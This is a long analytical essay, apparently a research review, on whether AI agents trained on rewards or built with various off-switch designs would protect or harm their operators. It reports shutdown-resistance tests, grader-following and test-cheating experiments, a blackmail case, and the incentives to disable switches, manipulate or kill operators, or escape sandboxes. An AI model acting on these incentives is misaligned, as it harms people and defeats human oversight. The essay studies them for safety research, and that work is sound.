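Each reward moves the value function's estimate towards the reward that followed. If a press delivers a reward of 1 and the estimate moves halfway there each time, the estimated value of seeing somebody press the button rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 over three presses. The agent can now look for ways to bring about another press, including in situations it has never met. Byrnes compares this to a person who eats one delicious meal at a restaurant and can then book a table and work out the bus route to get back there.

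Byrnes sets several conditions. The agent should understand the world reasonably well before anyone presses the button, and it has to experience some presses rather than just be told about them. It needs to see the press, perhaps on a video feed, so that an obvious event comes just before every reward. Designers should greatly weaken or switch off any other source of reward, such as a curiosity bonus, and might also wipe the preferences the agent has already learned. People should press the button whenever they have promised to, so that the agent trusts them. Byrnes also assumes enough security that the agent can't take the button or manipulate its owners.

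The resulting agent would want a person to press the button, not the reward itself. Byrnes compares it to a hungry person, who wants to eat rather than to get the reward that eating produces in the brain. This appears to help the preservation argument, since the agent's target is a human act and not a number in memory. But the same learning process could later change the target. If a robot arm pressed the button and the reward still arrived, the agent's estimate of a robot press would climb through 0.5 and 0.75, just as its estimate of a human press did.

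Byrnes calls the scheme a terrible plan and says people should abandon the whole line of thinking. He wrote about it partly because he expects somebody to be tempted to try it. People could have the agent design a better way of aligning AI and have a second copy criticise its proposals. Byrnes doubts this would work, because both copies would pursue the buttons and might cooperate to get them.

Byrnes also considers hiding the button. People could pause the agent after it wrote an email, score the email, and deliver the reward without the agent noticing the pause. The agent would then find writing a good email satisfying in itself, and would see no button press to want. Byrnes still expects trouble, because the agent might learn to value seeming to do well, and to avoid getting caught rather than avoid misbehaving. It might then send out a copy of itself to gain power. An agent trained this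 way would have no particular attachment to the people who scored its emails.

### Objections to Byrnes's plan

One reader pointed out that drug addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, or look for a better one. An AI might likewise treat its desire for the button as foreign to its other goals and remove it, or pursue a distorted version of the feeling a press produced. Byrnes replied that addicts want to quit because they have other desires, so he would switch off the AI's other desires first. An agent that came to want other red buttons would press them, receive no reward, and lose interest. This reply assumes that the agent keeps learning, and that security prevents it from altering itself or connecting a new button to its reward channel.

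When another reader asked how the plan fits with Turner's essay, Byrnes thought both arguments were right. Turner denies that every trained agent must want its reward button pressed, while Byrnes claims only that designers could produce an agent that does. Designers might therefore make the first premise true with particular methods, but it doesn't follow simply from using rewards.

A third reader thought that trying to make AIs seek reward might be useful for a while, because such AIs might be less likely to scheme for long-term goals. The reader imagined limiting the AIs' concern to a single training episode. That would reduce their motive to take over the reward process, but it would also leave them little reason to keep anyone alive for later episodes.

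Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AIs what they want when that takes few resources, and names reward-seeking as a likely example. Developers would withhold the reward if they caught the AI acting dangerously, and the AI would have less to gain from disempowering them. But the agent in the running example already receives full reward at every step. A takeover tempts it because people might halt it and end the reward. A larger reward wouldn't remove that temptation unless the agent could get enough to stop wanting more, or cared little about the distant future.

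Another question is whether an agent that thought carefully about its own values would keep only its desire for button presses. It might also have come to value, for their own sake, things that had helped it predict presses, such as gaining knowledge or seeing a person walk towards the button.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Marklund and colleagues studied this confusion in the reward function, using the three-state example described earlier. Suppose the reward is 100 at the end and −1 at the means, and the agent has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the common state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a faulty reward function gives 2 instead of −1 for each step at the means. Under that function, staying at the means earns 2 per step, while full rounds average only 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and receives −1 per step under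 the true reward function.

The faulty function could come from a common way of learning what people want. Developers show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The usual method assumes that people choose the clip containing more reward, but people also take into account what happens after the clip ends. They may prefer a clip that ends at the means because they know what comes next, and the method would then treat the means as rewarding in itself.

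A state's value is the total future reward that people expect from it. Marklund and his co-authors proved that the method learns the value function, apart from a constant, instead of the reward function if each clip covers a single move, the comparisons link every state, people judge by value in a particular way, and the data are unlimited. In the example above, the end's value is about 99 higher than the common state's, and the value of the means is about 97 higher, so the learned function would rate the means almost as highly as the end.

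Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can trap the agent in the same way. A similar failure occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder to get a key. The reward function it learned from people gave reward for being near the key, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

In the AAAI-26 version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues prove the severe result only for the three-state example and leave a more general theorem to later work. They also expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for most real settings.

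They apply the idea to shutdown without proving a further theorem. The usual worry is that an agent will stay on as a means to some other goal. Here, its owners' final goal is for it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are means to that goal, and a confused reward function rewards the agent for taking them. Since shutting down would end those rewards, the agent may get the most reward by always approaching shutdown and never reaching it. AIs designed to seek shutdown, such as those Goldstein and Robinson proposed, could behave this way if they learned their goal from human comparisons.

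The confusion might also work in people's favour. People comparing clips of a system that depends on a human operator might prefer those that end with the operator in good health, because they expect the system to do better afterwards. The learned reward function would then reward the operator's health directly. The agent could keep protecting the operator after it had found a substitute, just as Alice would keep eating vegetables if she had come to like them.

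The reward for human survival would have to be large. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step for its task and an extra b for each step on which people are alive, and people have a 1% chance per step of halting it with a stop signal. Keeping them alive is then worth about 50 × (1 + b) to the agent and removing them is worth 100, so b has to be about 1, as large as the task reward. If the agent also values people's survival after it has been switched off, keeping them alive is worth about 50 + 100b, so b only has to be about 0.5.

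Even then, the agent might protect people in a way nobody wanted. Marklund and his co-authors imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. It gets reward whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion, so it never cures anyone, because a cured patient would leave. An agent rewarded for protecting people might similarly keep them in some danger so that it can go on protecting them, or confine them somewhere safe forever. Marklund and his co-authors don't consider human survival as a means, and whether training would ever turn it into an end is speculation.

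### Whether language models follow their grader

Researchers can't easily tell whether a trained model pursues its grader's approval, because a model that aims to do the task well usually behaves the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automated grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed the preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

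They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right target, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The team then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or mixed on others. The snapshots' responses to conflicts between users, leadership and European law changed much less.

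In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. But it became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so its good behaviour apparently depended on what it predicted would score well.

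This is evidence that training can make a model care about the grader, but it doesn't establish the first premise. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. The second kind of model would have no reason to please graders who could no longer affect it. The experiment also doesn't show a model planning for a long stream of future rewards. The grader in the documents was an automated program, and a model that wanted that program's approval could keep getting it after everyone had died.

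Other experiments show that rewards can strongly shape behaviour, even against a model's earlier training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small OpenAI model a set of rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating.

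Without the rules, the model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat, even when Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding them for following the rules during the same training. But on written tasks unlike the coding exercises, these models cheated less than the original model. This fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens particular habits in particular settings.

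Højmark and his co-authors found a broader effect in a larger model. Training it to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points on tasks outside the training. Rewarding cheating may therefore sometimes teach a model to follow graders in general.

Cheating after training is harder to interpret. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objected to calling o3's lies to users "reward hacking", because a model receives no reward in ordinary use. It may have learned to cheat when training rewarded cheating, but he noted that nobody outside OpenAI had shown this.

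### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

Shutdown tests measure more directly whether models resist people who try to stop them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen leading models. Each model worked on a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

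Clearer instructions lowered the rate. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt said that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

A team at Google DeepMind thought the remaining resistance might come from confusion about what the models were supposed to do. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model with a strong desire to survive should have resisted after that explanation.

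Thorstad concludes that the experiment gives little reason to fear catastrophe. It used a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and cites another test in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to switch it off.

The effect of wording is hard to explain if these models are maximisers with a fixed goal of finishing the task. Such an agent would lose as much by being switched off after a clear instruction as after a vague one, so it would change its behaviour only if the instruction changed what it expected to gain. But a model that pursued its grader's approval might comply with a clear instruction because it indicates what the grader would reward. A capable maximiser might also comply if it recognised the test and expected people to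 retrain it for resisting. Højmark and colleagues put their invented preferences into training documents rather than the prompt, partly because models can recognise a test and behave as the tester seems to want.

Low resistance in these tests therefore doesn't show that a future utility maximiser would accept shutdown, nor does high resistance show that current models are utility maximisers. The tests are even weaker evidence about whether such an agent would protect people, because the models received no reward while they worked on the maths problems and didn't need a living person to keep sending them anything. To test the preservation argument, researchers would first have to train a model on a signal from a person it could observe, and then offer it a substitute.

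## The stop signal as information, and other shutdown designs

People who stop a machine reduce its future reward, but they also reveal that they disliked what it was doing. An agent that wants to do what people want could value the person at the switch as a source of information. Other designs make the agent indifferent to being stopped, make it want to be stopped, or give it no preference about how long it runs. All of these designs are meant to produce an agent that lets people switch it off, but they differ in whether they would also give it a reason to keep those people alive.

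### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, describes a robot that is considering an action. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what she wants.

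Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8.

If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −8. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

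The paper proves this in general. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This depends on the press carrying information about the action. A robot would gain nothing by letting lightning switch it off, because lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

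Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e.

This is more than 2.8 only when e is below about 0.35. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

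### How the reason fades

The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the less it gains by asking:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The same numbers show that the robot has only a limited need for a living human to answer its question. If nobody could answer, the robot in the first row could still act on its best guess and expect 2.8 instead of 6, a loss of 3.2, whereas an agent rewarded through a continue signal would lose nearly all its reward. Once she has answered, the robot knows whether the action is good and gains nothing by asking again. If it faced a new, equally uncertain decision at every step, with γ at 0.99, her answers would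 be worth 320 in total. A robot with varied work therefore has a more lasting reason to keep an adviser than one that repeats the same job.

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that its human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 5.08. A computer model of her past choices that errs 5% of the time would be a better source of information, worth 5.54.

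The robot has another reason to keep her alive. Its goal is her utility, and she presumably wants to live, so a plan that killed her should score very badly. This reason could last after the robot had nothing left to learn. But it comes from the goal the designers chose, not from the stop signal, and it is only as reliable as the robot's beliefs about what she wants. A robot that was wrongly certain it knew her wishes might see no value in her life or her objections.

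Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was less useful to the human, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Misleading answers

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions whether uncertainty is enough to make an AI defer to humans. In his main example, an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the value of her stay is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while deferring to an Alice who always answers correctly has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

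Rob gains so little by asking that if Alice's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, he does better by booking without asking. A bad connection might garble her reply, or she might lie about what she wants, perhaps even to herself.

Neth separates deferring to Alice from learning what she thinks. If her answer had a 2% chance of being misleading, Rob would lose nothing by listening, as long as it could ignore her, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Her answer would then be worth nothing to Rob, so the stop signal would give it no reason to keep her alive.

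An agent might also not value information. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives special weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. A utility-maximising agent meets the first condition by definition but can fail the second. Exact belief revision takes so much computation that real systems could at best approximate it, and Neth argues that an agent aware of this can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

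Whether Rob defers depends on its starting beliefs about human preferences. Neth thinks those beliefs are probably just as hard to get right as a written description of the preferences, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI were confident enough that people would accept this, it would go ahead without asking.

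### Learning from choices

The original game doesn't model how the robot learns what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. The human sends the robot a set of her choices, and the robot estimates her utility from them before deciding whether to act, defer or do nothing. In the paper's example, the robot learns how much butter she likes in a risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes. She is fallible in a realistic way, choosing almost at random when she finds two recipes nearly equal and reliably when she finds them very different.

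They object to an earlier version of the game in which an irrational human tries to minimise her own utility and the robot never learns what she likes. Using their own version, they confirm that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. They also show that the human has no incentive to lie to the robot. This answers part of Neth's worry, but it doesn't rule out honest mistakes, self-deception or a bad connection.

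The robot cannot work out the exact size of her utilities from her choices, because many utility functions would produce the same choices. But it only needs to know whether she would prefer a new recipe to her usual one, and it can learn this from enough comparisons. As the robot learns her taste in butter, it has less to gain from asking her.

### Compensation for being stopped

Under utility indifference, by contrast, the agent learns nothing from a press and receives compensation for it. The 2022 forum proposal for a button that gives an AI its expected future reward was a version of this. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website about AI alignment, lists three aims. The AI should want to preserve the switch and its effect even if it can modify itself, it should not want to prevent a press, and it should not want to cause one.

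Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tested how far a design based on Stuart Armstrong's work meets such aims. The agent has one utility function for its normal work and another that rewards it for shutting down safely. If somebody presses the button, it receives the shutdown utility plus a correction f, where

f = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses).

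If normal work is worth 100 and a safe shutdown is worth 1, the correction is 99, and the agent expects 100 whether or not anybody presses the button. The correction is fixed after a press, so the agent then gets the most by shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

Unfortunately, the same proof also implies that the agent won't accept any loss in its normal work to make sure that a shutdown succeeds, however large the penalty for failure. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machines and could make them stop when somebody presses the button, but doing so would lower its normal utility by 0.001. If it leaves the feature out, the machines will keep going after a press, for which the shutdown utility imposes a penalty of 1,000. The agent still leaves it out, because the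 penalty lowers its expected shutdown utility by 1,000 and therefore raises the correction by the same amount.

### What indifference means for the operator

The person who presses the button is also part of the shutdown system. Before a press, the agent behaves exactly like one that does its normal work and believes nobody will ever press the button. Suppose an operator's only job is to watch the agent and stop it if necessary. If the operator fell ill, the agent would not give up even 0.001 of normal utility to fetch a doctor.

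The agent also wouldn't give up any utility to kill the operator, since it gains nothing by avoiding a press. But if it could gain 0.001 in utility by diverting the electricity that heats the operator's room, it would do so even if the operator froze to death, unless its normal utility function gave some value to the operator's life. Like the 2022 proposal, this design gives the agent no reason to protect the operator.

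Soares and his co-authors describe one odd exception, in which a coin toss gives the agent a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The correction makes the agent value a press at 10 as well, so it builds the arm.

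This agent might value an operator who reliably pressed the stop button after bad news, but a mechanical arm that did the same would be just as useful to it. An agent that can't reach its button might even commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people would stop it.

### Repairs to indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare this design with a later variant, causal indifference. In that variant, the agent adds up how well its plan would do in two imagined cases, one where it is instructed to shut down and one where it isn't. It treats the instruction as fixed in each case, so it has no incentive to influence what people decide. But because the shutdown case counts toward the total, it has an incentive to stay able to shut down and to avoid building other agents that won't.

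The construction machines would therefore stop. But the calculation assumes that an instruction arrives and doesn't cover whether anyone is left to send it. The agent has a reason to maintain its receiver but not to protect the person at the transmitter. Carey and Everitt note a milder form of this gap, in which the agent has no incentive to give people the information they need to choose well.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, attributes part of the original difficulty to how Soares and colleagues modelled their agent. They placed its utility function outside the world, where nothing could change it, so the agent had no reason to guard it. Holtman places the reward function inside the world, so the agent protects it, including the part that responds to the button.

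Holtman's test case is a simulated car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until people press a button, and loses it 2 points afterwards. An electric car always earns 1 point. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without compensation, the agent lobbies for a later press. Compensation stops it from lobbying in either direction.

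In a further simulation, the agent could also press the button itself or disable it permanently. It did one or the other when this raised that step's output by 1%, left the button alone when this lowered output by 1%, and had no preference when output was equal. Holtman recommends building the button so that interfering with it uses a lot of resources. Killing everyone who might press the button would have the same effect as disabling it, so on these results the agent would spare them only if killing them reduced the factory's output.

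### Requiring a human who can object

Carey and Everitt also give three conditions for people to be in control of a shutdown. The agent must be obedient, so that it shuts down whenever somebody asks. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, so that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her than stopping it. And it must be cautious, so that shutting it down would not leave her worse off than some neutral level.

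Without the third condition, an agent could obey every shutdown request but make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would have no reason to issue one. For example, it could run an electricity grid that would fail without it.

These conditions come closest to giving the agent a reason to keep an operator alive because she can stop it. A dead operator can't ask the agent to stop, so killing her breaks the second condition whenever continuing would be worse for people than stopping. Drugging or deceiving her may break it too, if she then no longer asks when she should. Most plans that kill people would also break the third condition, because shutting the agent down afterwards wouldn't bring them back. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average.

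They suggest building an agent that maximises any reward within these limits. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human, so the agent would need to know her true utility function. Designers who could supply that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a switch. The researchers hope that other methods could approximate the conditions, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, or using tools that detect lying. But the proof requires her to be vigilant with certainty, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of that.

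An AI can also know what someone wants without leaving her in control. One agent in their analysis is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still shuts down exactly when she would be better off without it, because it has worked out what she really prefers, and it can do this even if she isn't free to express those preferences. But if she wanted to be obeyed, the chatbot would fail her every time.

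### Agents that want to be off

Goldstein and Robinson propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would be useless if it could reach the button immediately, so its designers put an obstacle in the way. They might keep the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, for example, and open the safe when the AI has finished its work. The AI then has to do the work to be shut down, unless it can break the code. If it learns to do that, it will switch itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

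Goldstein and Robinson also think such an AI would be less likely to compete with people for resources. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may go on making and counting paperclips forever. An AI that wants to be off has nothing left to check once it succeeds. They concede that it might want to disempower humanity first, if it thought people might block its attempt to shut down and never let it try again. But an attack on humanity could also fail, so they expect a straightforward attempt at shutdown to be more reliable. People who noticed an attack could also let the AI shut down at once instead of fighting it.

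That last option shows why an AI might gain from doing harm. Soares and colleagues warned that if an agent values shutdown highly and can't press the button itself, it may do harm deliberately to make people press it. Suppose being off is worth 1, γ is 0.99, and people have promised to shut the AI down after a task that takes 100 steps. Doing the task is worth about 0.37 to the AI, while frightening people into pressing the button at the next step would be worth 0.99. Even if a failed attempt meant that people never shut it down, the AI would do better by trying to frighten them whenever its chance of success was above about 37%. If the task took ten steps, that chance would have to be above about 91%.

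People could remove this incentive by refusing to press the button when the AI threatens them. But then they would have to leave a dangerous machine running, which the button was supposed to prevent.

An AI that wants to be off may also be willing to kill people to achieve that. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. If it regarded all its copies as the same AI, it might try to destroy the whole world.

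Conitzer tries to make shutdown, which is harmless, easier for an AI to reach than a dangerous escape. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a program can do. The inner one is deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as people can make it. Any dangerous skill should let the AI escape the inner sandbox before the outer one. For example, an AI that could work out what people are thinking well enough to manipulate them could solve a set of easier puzzles about what other people are thinking, and an AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could visit a particular page and be shut down at once.

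Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous AI, but the proof depends on strong assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which an AI can open the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger. That AI must press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer doubts that people would stop, since they could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

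The sandboxes make the AI less likely to harm people to get itself shut down, but they also remove its one reason to keep people alive, since it no longer needs anyone to press the button. People may also come to depend on the AI. Conitzer imagines a system that works for so long without finding its way out of the sandboxes that humanity can't manage without it, and then succeeds in shutting itself down.

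### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under some fairly weak conditions, an agent that can rank any two outcomes will often try to cause or prevent a shutdown, even when this means giving up something it values. More patient agents will give up more. Thornley therefore proposes agents that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down. Thornley's agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length, so in a run of 20 steps it would rather earn 20 than 5, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

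Having no preference between two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. If the agent were indifferent between any two outcomes of different lengths, it would be indifferent between earning 20 in 20 steps and earning 10 in 10 steps, and also between earning 10 in 10 steps and earning 5 in 20 steps. It would then have to be indifferent between earning 20 and earning 5 in the same 20 steps. A tiny bonus on one side also ends indifference, whereas someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose when one of them offers an extra dollar. Thornley's design therefore doesn't need the exact compensation that utility indifference requires. But a utility-maximising agent ranks every pair of outcomes by one number, so Thornley's agent isn't a utility maximiser, and the first premise of the preservation argument doesn't hold for it.

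Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, without discounting, and its task lasts 20 steps. There is a 50% chance that people will halt it after ten. By giving up the first step's work, it can block the button and reduce that chance to 1%:

| | Earnings if halted after 10 steps | Earnings if it runs for 20 | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 18.9 |

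An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because doing so yields 18.9, compared with 15 for leaving it alone. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Blocking the button yields less in both short and long runs, so the agent leaves it alone.

The same comparison shows when the AI would kill the operator. If the killing takes one step but frees enough resources to double the AI's earnings afterwards, the AI earns 18 instead of 10 when the run is short and 38 instead of 20 when it is long, so it kills the operator. Having no incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't stop it from killing people whose deaths are useful to it in other ways.

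Whether Thornley's agent would save the operator depends on whether it keeps running when the operator's signal stops. Suppose the operator will die after five steps unless the agent spends the first step on treatment. If the signal supplies the reward but the agent keeps running without it, the agent earns 5 in a run of either length if it leaves the operator untreated. If it gives the treatment, it earns 9 in a short run or 19 in a long one, so it has a reason to do so. If the agent instead halts when the signal stops, the operator's death only shortens the run, and the agent has no preference between short and long runs. A signal that keeps the machine running therefore gives Thornley's agent no reason to protect people, though it gives an ordinary maximiser a strong one.

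Thornley and colleagues trained small agents in simple grid worlds with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to work effectively whichever length they chose. Nobody knows whether a similar method would work on a system capable of threatening its operators.

### The designs compared

The third column lists only the reasons that come from the design itself. An agent could have other reasons if its task or final goal gave value to human lives.

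| Design | Attitude to the switch | Reason to keep humans alive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Leaves it alone while a human's choice is informative enough | Their answers, while the agent is uncertain and has no better source, and their own wish to live, if it knows of it | Confidence or misleading answers can end its deference |
| Utility indifference | Gives up nothing to cause or prevent a press | None, except perhaps to press after bad news | It gives up nothing to keep the shutdown working |
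| Causal indifference | Prepares to obey but doesn't try to influence the instruction | None | It has no incentive to keep people informed, or to keep anyone there to give the instruction |
| Carey and Everitt's three conditions | Obeys, and makes sure a human can judge when to use it | Somebody has to be able to object | The agent has to know what is good for people |
| Shutdown-seeking AI | Wants somebody to use it, or uses it itself | Somebody may have to press it, but only once | It may do harm to get itself stopped |
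| Thornley's agents | Have no preference about when it is used | Only if people raise what the agent earns in a run of a given length | They may still kill if it pays at every length |

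## The dispute over safeguards: LeCun, Zador and Russell

Some AI researchers think these designs address a problem that competent engineers would never create. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued this in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, reproduces the discussion. Nobody in it proposed a reward that depends on a stop signal, but one of LeCun's safeguards comes close.

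### What the coffee model proves

In the formal version of Russell's coffee example, a human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the robot's best policy necessarily includes pressing that button, even though the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

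Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and is five steps away, and the human has a 1% chance at each step of switching the robot off. If the robot ignores its button, it delivers the coffee with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If it first spends a step pressing the button, during which the human can still switch it off, the probability is 99%. Without discounting, pressing the button first is the better plan, and it would still be better if the risk per step were one in a million.

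But "however small" is true only if pressing the button has no downside for the robot. At γ = 0.99, the extra step makes the coffee worth 1% less. With a 1% risk per step, pressing is still better, at 0.93 against 0.90. With a 0.1% risk, pressing is slightly worse, at 0.941 against 0.946.

Russell's model refutes, by counterexample, the claim that a machine needs a built-in drive to survive before it will harm someone who might stop it. It doesn't show how many real machines would have such an objective, such a button, or the ability to plan its use. The human in the model also contributes nothing to the robot's reward. If the robot were rewarded only when she took the cup, it would gain nothing by switching her off first, and it would have a reason to keep her safe until then.

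### LeCun's replies

LeCun replied that the robot's motive to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off. That is true of a single errand, but the robot in the model presses its button before it delivers the coffee. By the same reasoning, a robot rewarded for one cup stops needing the human as soon as she takes it, so it then has no motive to protect her. Both motives last longer in a machine that earns reward at every step for years.

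He also thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which are parts of the objective that penalise harmful behaviour. He said they would also have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms later. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, when nobody would leave out the brakes.

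The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee robot without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a human life. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many such caveats to write down and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release AI before it is safe enough. Russell argued that nobody could work out the right objective in advance. He wanted machines to stay uncertain about their objective, as the robot does in the off-switch game.

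LeCun also argued that people could defeat a dangerous machine by force. Even a superintelligent machine, he said, is limited by physics, and its size and needs leave it open to attack, just as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. People could also build a second machine designed only to neutralise the first. He said the second would win every time if the two had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence for "always", and a dangerous machine might already have acquired more computing resources than its rival.

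LeCun suggested that powerful AIs could also set the objectives of other AIs, as the discriminator does in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces outputs such as images and the discriminator classifies them as real or fake. Bengio objected that such discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the other program continues, that program eventually produces a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts. A machine trained against an unchanging guardian might similarly find one trick that the guardian always accepts.

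### A stop signal as a safeguard term

If designers follow LeCun's advice and subtract points from the coffee robot's reward whenever a human sends a stop signal, he would expect the robot to avoid whatever makes people send the signal. He pointed out that laws work the same way, by giving people an instrumental goal of not stealing to avoid punishment.

The robot would behave as he expects if it could not interfere with the sender, but in Russell's model it can. Switching off the human prevents both the penalty and the interruption, so the safeguard term gives the robot a second reason to press its button. A larger penalty only strengthens that reason, as the earlier example showed. A car's brakes don't have this problem because a car has no objective that it could advance by cutting its own brake line.

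The comparison with law has the same limit, because punishment deters only thieves who can't get rid of the police. A stop signal in the reward therefore adds little protection of its own against a machine that can reach the person sending the signal. Designers would have to rely on LeCun's other safeguards, such as guardian machines, to keep the machine away from the sender.

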